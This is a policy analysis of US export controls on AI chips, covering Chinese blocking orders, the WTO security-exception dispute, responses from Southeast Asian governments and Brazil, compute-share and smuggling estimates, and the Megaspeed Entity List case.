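A Taiwanese chip-packaging company with a plant in Suzhou might refuse to deliver processors to an AI developer in Shenzhen because BIS has denied the license. If China had formally identified the BIS rule as improper, the developer could sue, and the Chinese government could freeze the plant's assets. If the company delivered the processors, BIS could cut it off from American machines and software. A company that can't make advanced products without American tools would probably obey BIS and accept the losses in China, because the decree makes compliance with US rules more expensive but doesn't provide a replacement for those tools.

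China issued its first blocking order on May 2, 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese citizens and organizations to recognize or comply with US sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of buying Iranian oil. The ministry relied on the older blocking measures, not on Decree 835. Blocking orders work better for oil than for AI chips, because no order from Beijing can make Nvidia ship a B200. Chinese refiners, by contrast, can keep buying, refining and selling oil as long as Chinese banks and customers deal with them, and a blocking order applies to those banks and customers.

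A blocking order might be more useful when the United States tries to stop others from buying Chinese chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend processors probably violated US rules. China's Ministry of Commerce then announced that anyone who helped implement the guidance could be breaking Chinese law, as Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports. A Chinese cloud company that rejected Ascend chips for fear of BIS would therefore risk legal trouble in China. However, most of the pressure falls on companies with business in China, and a data center operator in Portugal with no such business has little reason to worry.

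The European Union's 1996 blocking statute covers only the foreign laws named in its annex, which are US measures against Cuba and Iran. The annex does not list ECRA or the chip rules, so a Dutch or German company can comply with them without breaking the statute. The European Commission could add them, unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected.

The EU has little reason to use its blocking statute against US chip controls. European governments share some American concerns about China, and the Netherlands has its own controls on chipmaking machines. The statute also has a poor record. The Commission updated it in 2018 after Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway because it couldn't risk losing access to American finance. European objections to the AI Diffusion Rule fared better without any blocking law,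 since BIS gave damaged relations with other countries as one reason for dropping the rule. But American companies were lobbying against it at the same time, so it is impossible to tell how much the diplomatic complaints mattered.

### China's case at the World Trade Organization

In December 2022 China opened a WTO dispute, DS615, over the chip controls that BIS had introduced that October. It relies mainly on Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which prohibits export restrictions other than duties and similar charges, and expressly mentions export licenses. A license requirement with a presumption of denial restricts exports. China lost a case under the same article in 2014, when WTO judges ruled against its export quotas on rare earths, and it abolished the quotas the following year.

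The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or the trade in arms or other goods to supply a military, or if the government takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the decision entirely to the government taking the action, so a WTO panel cannot review it.

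Panels have rejected that position since 2019, when one ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russia's limits on goods crossing Russian territory. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed. If one did, the government could define its own security interests as long as it acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection with them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but ruled that Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster had no plausible connection with its security.

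The United States lost two sets of cases at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Panels found that worldwide overproduction of steel and aluminum was not serious enough to justify Trump's first-term tariffs. Another panel ruled against a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". It accepted that the United States had real concerns about freedom in Hong Kong, but found no emergency, partly because the two sides had kept up most of their trade and cooperation.

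China could make good use of the Hong Kong decision. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, agreed to cut tariffs and set up a joint Board of Trade, so relations between their countries don't resemble those between Russia and Ukraine. The United States could instead rely on the clause about supplying a military, which covers goods supplied "directly or indirectly" for that purpose. That argument is strong for a chip going to a Chinese army laboratory. Applying it to a server for an online retailer would take many more steps of reasoning, although the American view that China uses civilian companies to develop military technology would help.

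Brazil or Malaysia might have a stronger claim than China because neither is in a crisis with the United States. GATT also requires a member's export rules to treat all other members alike, but a seller now needs a license to ship an H100 server to Brazil and not to Chile. The United States would reply that the emergency concerns China and that chips reach China through third countries. Article XXI does not expressly require the emergency to involve the complaining country.

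Winning would achieve little in either case. The losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The United States appealed its losses over steel and Hong Kong, so those rulings have had no legal effect. Even a final ruling would only allow the winner to impose trade penalties, which China already does without WTO authorization. DS615 appears to have gone no further than consultations, the opening stage of a dispute.

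### Cooperation by the newly listed countries

Because BIS takes a government's cooperation into account when it decides applications, a government that refused to help would hurt its own companies' chances.

Banks have added to the pressure by asking whether projects they finance comply with US export rules. The Indonesian cloud company Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September to buy Nvidia equipment, but had not drawn on it by early December because lenders wanted to know whether the chips could legally come to Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Lenders also asked whether a planned site in South Korea for a Chinese social media company would need a license. The Indonesian and South Korean governments can't reassure the banks because only BIS can issue the license.

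Malaysia has gone furthest in adapting its own rules. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. It never required a license to import them, and data centers didn't have to disclose their customers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-center capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia makes its cloud partners limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their business, just below the share at which BIS now claims its 2023 rule required a license.

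After the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said, "We will comply." On December 1, Johari told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips, explaining, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

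Malaysia plans to make data centers report how many AI processors they import. The requirement will apply only to processors under US export control, Johari explained in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so its scope will change whenever BIS changes its list. A wider data-center bill should reach Parliament in 2027. Malaysia hopes for clearer rules and quicker approvals in return, but BIS has not promised either.

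Singapore is more guarded. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against companies that use the country to get around them. He offered to help American officials carry out checks there, as they did at one data-center company in June 2025, and said the government knows exactly how data centers in Singapore use advanced chips. The day after the announcement, Singapore's digital minister met Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on "trusted access" for Singaporean users, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore can show BIS where the chips are, which gives it an advantage over Malaysia in these talks.

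Indonesia's first response was more defensive. Its digital minister, Meutya Hafid, told The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026) that Indonesia's use of the chips broke no international law and that it was non-aligned and a friend of the United States. Ten days later she announced that ministries would agree on a common position, that the government would talk to Washington, and that it was urging data centers to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) quoted her in Indonesian as saying, "Indonesia chooses the path of dialogue."

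Brazil came closest to resisting the rule. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government considered contesting it or negotiating over it, but officials acknowledged that the United States has broad control over the supply of these chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. The government set up a task force to measure the damage. The Brazilian software association ABES complained that the exemption for American-owned buyers would create unequal competition (Exame, *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA*, 2026). Brazil can formally submit that complaint to BIS while the comment period is open.

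These governments might do better by working together. According to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Indonesia urged his government to coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. So far each government seems to have dealt with Washington mostly alone. The United Arab Emirates had shown in July that a country bargaining separately could get easier terms.

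### Countries that make chipmaking machines

The Netherlands and Japan have more influence than the five newly listed countries because they supply machines that American companies can't fully replace. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines and the only maker of the most advanced type.

In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands that they would restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines themselves. Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its control list that July, and the Netherlands began requiring licenses for some of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines in September. Both governments presented the measures as general security controls and avoided naming China as the target. In October 2023 BIS went beyond the Dutch list by claiming authority over two older ASML models if they contained any American parts. The Dutch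 government extended its own license requirement to those models in September 2024, which returned licensing decisions on them to the Netherlands.

BIS made this arrangement more general in December 2024, when it expanded its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machines but exempted exports from about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. BIS thus agreed not to use a power it claimed to have, a concession that China had failed to obtain with threats. In return, the exempted countries had to adopt much of the American policy as their own. The MATCH Act would weaken this bargain by requiring BIS to use its power if they didn't match new American restrictions.

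South Korea was not among the exempt countries, and it has bargained mainly for its own companies. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China at large factories that need American machines. In October 2023 South Korea's presidential office announced that the United States would let both companies keep supplying those factories indefinitely. BIS withdrew the permission in August 2025, effective at the end of the year, and the South Korean government had to negotiate again. The companies reportedly got approvals for 2026 only.

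South Korean companies are also cautious about the new rules. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after BIS issued the Remote Access Rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

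## How much of the chip trade the controls govern in practice

BIS claims jurisdiction over nearly all the chips that supply the world's AI computing power, but it decides on the sale of only some of them and can inspect very few. In some well-known cases it had the authority to act but did not use it.

### The share of computing power under US jurisdiction

The research organization Epoch AI measures AI computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch researcher Josh You (2026) put the world total at about 20 million in May 2026.

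Chinese manufacturers supplied a small part of that. They shipped 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply at most another 1.33 million. If all three million were as fast as an H100, they would make up 15 percent of the world total. Most are slower, and at half an H100's speed on average they would make up 7 or 8 percent.

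American companies designed about 85 to 93 percent of the world's AI computing power. The estimate is rough because it leaves out Chinese chips made before 2025 and combines two sets of data. BIS claims authority over a larger share, since it considers Huawei's Ascend processors probably subject to its rules.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They need no export license for chips they install in the United States or in the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so licensing decisions directly affect a minority of the world's chips. The government can regulate the five companies through ordinary domestic law, which may give it more control over their computing power than export rules do.

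Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 26, 2026, according to Observer, which cites the company's quarterly filing. That revenue includes products that need no license, so it does not measure how much of the trade BIS approved.

### What Chinese companies make

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 300,000 a year earlier. The figure comes from an IDC report described in Baptista and Pan's Reuters article, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Even if each chip matched an H100, the 2026 shipments would add less than 3 percent to the world total.

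IDC also counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, and none of the chips that BIS had approved under the January rule had shipped by then. IDC did not specify which products it counted or whether they included smuggled B200s and B300s. The number may also include older stock and chips too weak to need a license.

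Analysts disagree widely about market shares in China, as the forecasts in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) illustrate:

| Analyst and period | Nvidia's share | Chinese companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2025 | 55% | 41% |
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 34% | At least 47% |
| Bernstein, 2026 forecast | 8% | Not given |
| TrendForce, 2026 forecast, high-end chips | About 10%, including other foreign suppliers | Nearly 90% |

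The estimates differ partly because they count different chips. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count. The forecasts also change over time. In December 2025 TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take about 50 percent of the high-end market in 2026.

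Huawei's output depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aims to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than customers want, and that the price has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. SMIC makes the chip with a 7-nanometer-class process, without the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that ASML cannot sell to China. Without them, a foundry has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and tends to ruin more chips. The controls on chipmaking equipment therefore limit Chinese production more than the controls on chips do.

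### Estimates of diverted chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because its researchers had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The median is almost three times the number of H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years.

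The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year at that rate. This is close to the think tank's median, but it covers a different period, and smuggled chips may cost more than $30,000.

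Under the current administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. These are accusations, and they cover only the shipments investigators found. Nvidia has said it looked into earlier allegations of diversion and found no evidence.

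None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may give them more computing power than smuggling does.

### BIS's money, staff and inspections

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. The agency uses this money to write rules, process licenses and investigate violations for all the goods it controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals. It posts about a dozen export control officers abroad, and as recently as 2025 one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

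These officers carry out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether goods are where the seller said they would be and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS has no police powers abroad, so it needs the host government's consent. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and can delay them. Under a policy of October 2022, BIS can restrict exports to a company if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and can start adding the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. BIS applies these measures to the company because it has no direct way to make a government cooperate.

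Inspectors also learn less from checking chips than from checking most goods. They can count the servers in a data center but cannot tell by looking at them whether the customer using them is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

BIS has also used some of its powers less than it could have. After October 2025, it added no companies to the Entity List until November 2026. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that buying networks keep switching to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter. The administration held off adding more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

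### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that separated from a Chinese games company in 2023 and became an official Nvidia partner. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. *Jensen is out but Nvidia chips still hard to control* (Chng, 2026) gives a figure of at least $4.8 billion for Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix alone. The $4.6 billion is about 20 times BIS's yearly budget and would buy 115,000 chips if each cost $40,000, including its share of the server.

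Chng reports that much of the equipment came through the US arm of Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government has blacklisted, and that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese customers including Alibaba. She concludes that each step appeared defensible on paper and that the public record so far does not show that Megaspeed broke any law.

Commerce and the Justice Department published their account of the Megaspeed investigation in mid-November 2026. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also visited Megaspeed with Singapore law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.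 It has announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

BIS was investigating whether the chips had gone to China when it asked for Nvidia's records. In the same month, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Under that rule, Speedmatrix would have needed a license from BIS before receiving any large order, and 115,000 H100s would have been more than twice Malaysia's ordinary national cap.

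Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's decision, and has asked whether the "no sell" list covered its subsidiaries. RedState, a conservative news site, reports in *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) that the joint statement addressed neither point. Huang told Bloomberg in October that Nvidia had counted every processor at Megaspeed. Such a count would be evidence against smuggling, but not against remote use by Chinese customers.

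RedState reports that Singapore, which was also investigating, asked for American help in tracing server shipments, and that two unnamed sources described Washington's cooperation as limited. Inspections abroad require each government to help the other, and in this case Singapore may have had more reason to complain than BIS.

### The dispute over listing Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case became politically urgent in early November 2026, when news outlets reported that US officials suspected a former executive of the company of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

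Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then complained publicly that Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. He said four agencies had wanted the listing for months but Commerce "has the pen". Commerce has not explained the delay. President Trump later backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

Bessent's account raises the question of whether Commerce could have held up the listing on its own. The End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, adds companies to the list by majority vote. If four of its members had voted for the listing, Commerce could not have outvoted them. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the rule, so Commerce may have been able to delay the listing without winning a vote. No public record shows whether the committee voted before November.

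BIS filed the rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23 as Federal Register document 2026-23999, with publication scheduled for November 25, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The rule names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and covers everything subject to the EAR. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk, and it does not state in the rule that Megaspeed or anyone else diverted chips.

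Some details are disputed. The rule places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government says the company is not a Malaysian entity, and The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* describes it as an Indonesian subsidiary. In 2024 Megaspeed reported MSFusion, a Malaysian company also on the blacklist, as a wholly owned subsidiary, but The Straits Times' *Malaysian firm MSFusion, on US trade blacklist, denies equity links* reports that MSFusion denies any ownership link. Apex, another blacklisted company, belongs to Alibaba and had provided financing to Speedmatrix. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and promised to "seek all legal avenues", according to Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist*.

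### What the listing changed

McGuire argued that adding Megaspeed to the Entity List would hardly affect its chip purchases because BIS left out "Footnote 4", the marking that extends the ban to many foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this, and *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware) explains that the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule already covers powerful chips worldwide. BIS seems right about H100s and stronger chips, but McGuire's objection still applies to weaker chips made abroad, which Megaspeed may be able to buy without a license.

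For the strongest chips, the listing mainly replaced the Remote Access Rule's case-by-case review with a presumption of denial for the seven companies. The listing does not automatically extend to other companies the seven own, because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, but those companies would still need a license for covered chips in the five countries.

Megaspeed also keeps the chips it already has, despite the listing. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL-owned data center in Johor, Malaysia. YTL says it provided only space, power, cooling and connections, and that its arrangements were lawful. Under BIS's current reading of its 2023 rule, the chips would have needed a license if Alibaba used more than half of the site's computing power, but no agency has announced such a finding.

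Malaysia's investment authority planned to advise data centers not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them services. Malaysian officials were also examining whether Speedmatrix had sent any of its chips abroad. A government that controls access to data centers can do more about the chips installed there than BIS can from Washington, but Malaysia's measure is only advice.

### Whether wider rules increase control

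Critics say the controls push customers toward Chinese suppliers, and IDC's figures give this some support. Its growth rates imply that companies shipped about 1.9 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2025 and 5 percent more in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while shipments from all other suppliers rose by about 640,000 in total. Chinese buyers may even have gained computing power, because many of the lost Nvidia sales were probably of the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400. Huawei's Ascend chips score much higher.

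Beijing also contributed to American suppliers' loss of Chinese customers by promoting domestic chips and holding back the H200 even after BIS allowed it. Looser American rules would therefore not necessarily bring those customers back, although Beijing might have promoted its own suppliers less if it had never lost access to American ones.

Supporters of the controls can point to the shortage and rising price of Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba makes its own AI chips but still rented Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and smugglers would have no customers if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough. The shortage also leaves Huawei with few chips to offer a Malaysian or Brazilian company that fails to get a BIS license.

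The license requirement for the five countries will probably increase American control for now, because local cloud companies that can't get licenses are more likely to lose customers to American competitors than to switch to Huawei. The rule has been in force for less than three weeks, so there is no sales data yet to confirm this.

This could change if Chinese production keeps growing as fast as DIGITIMES expects. BIS can stop Nvidia from shipping an H200 to a data center in Johor, but if the data center bought Ascend chips from China instead, BIS could only punish the buyer afterward.
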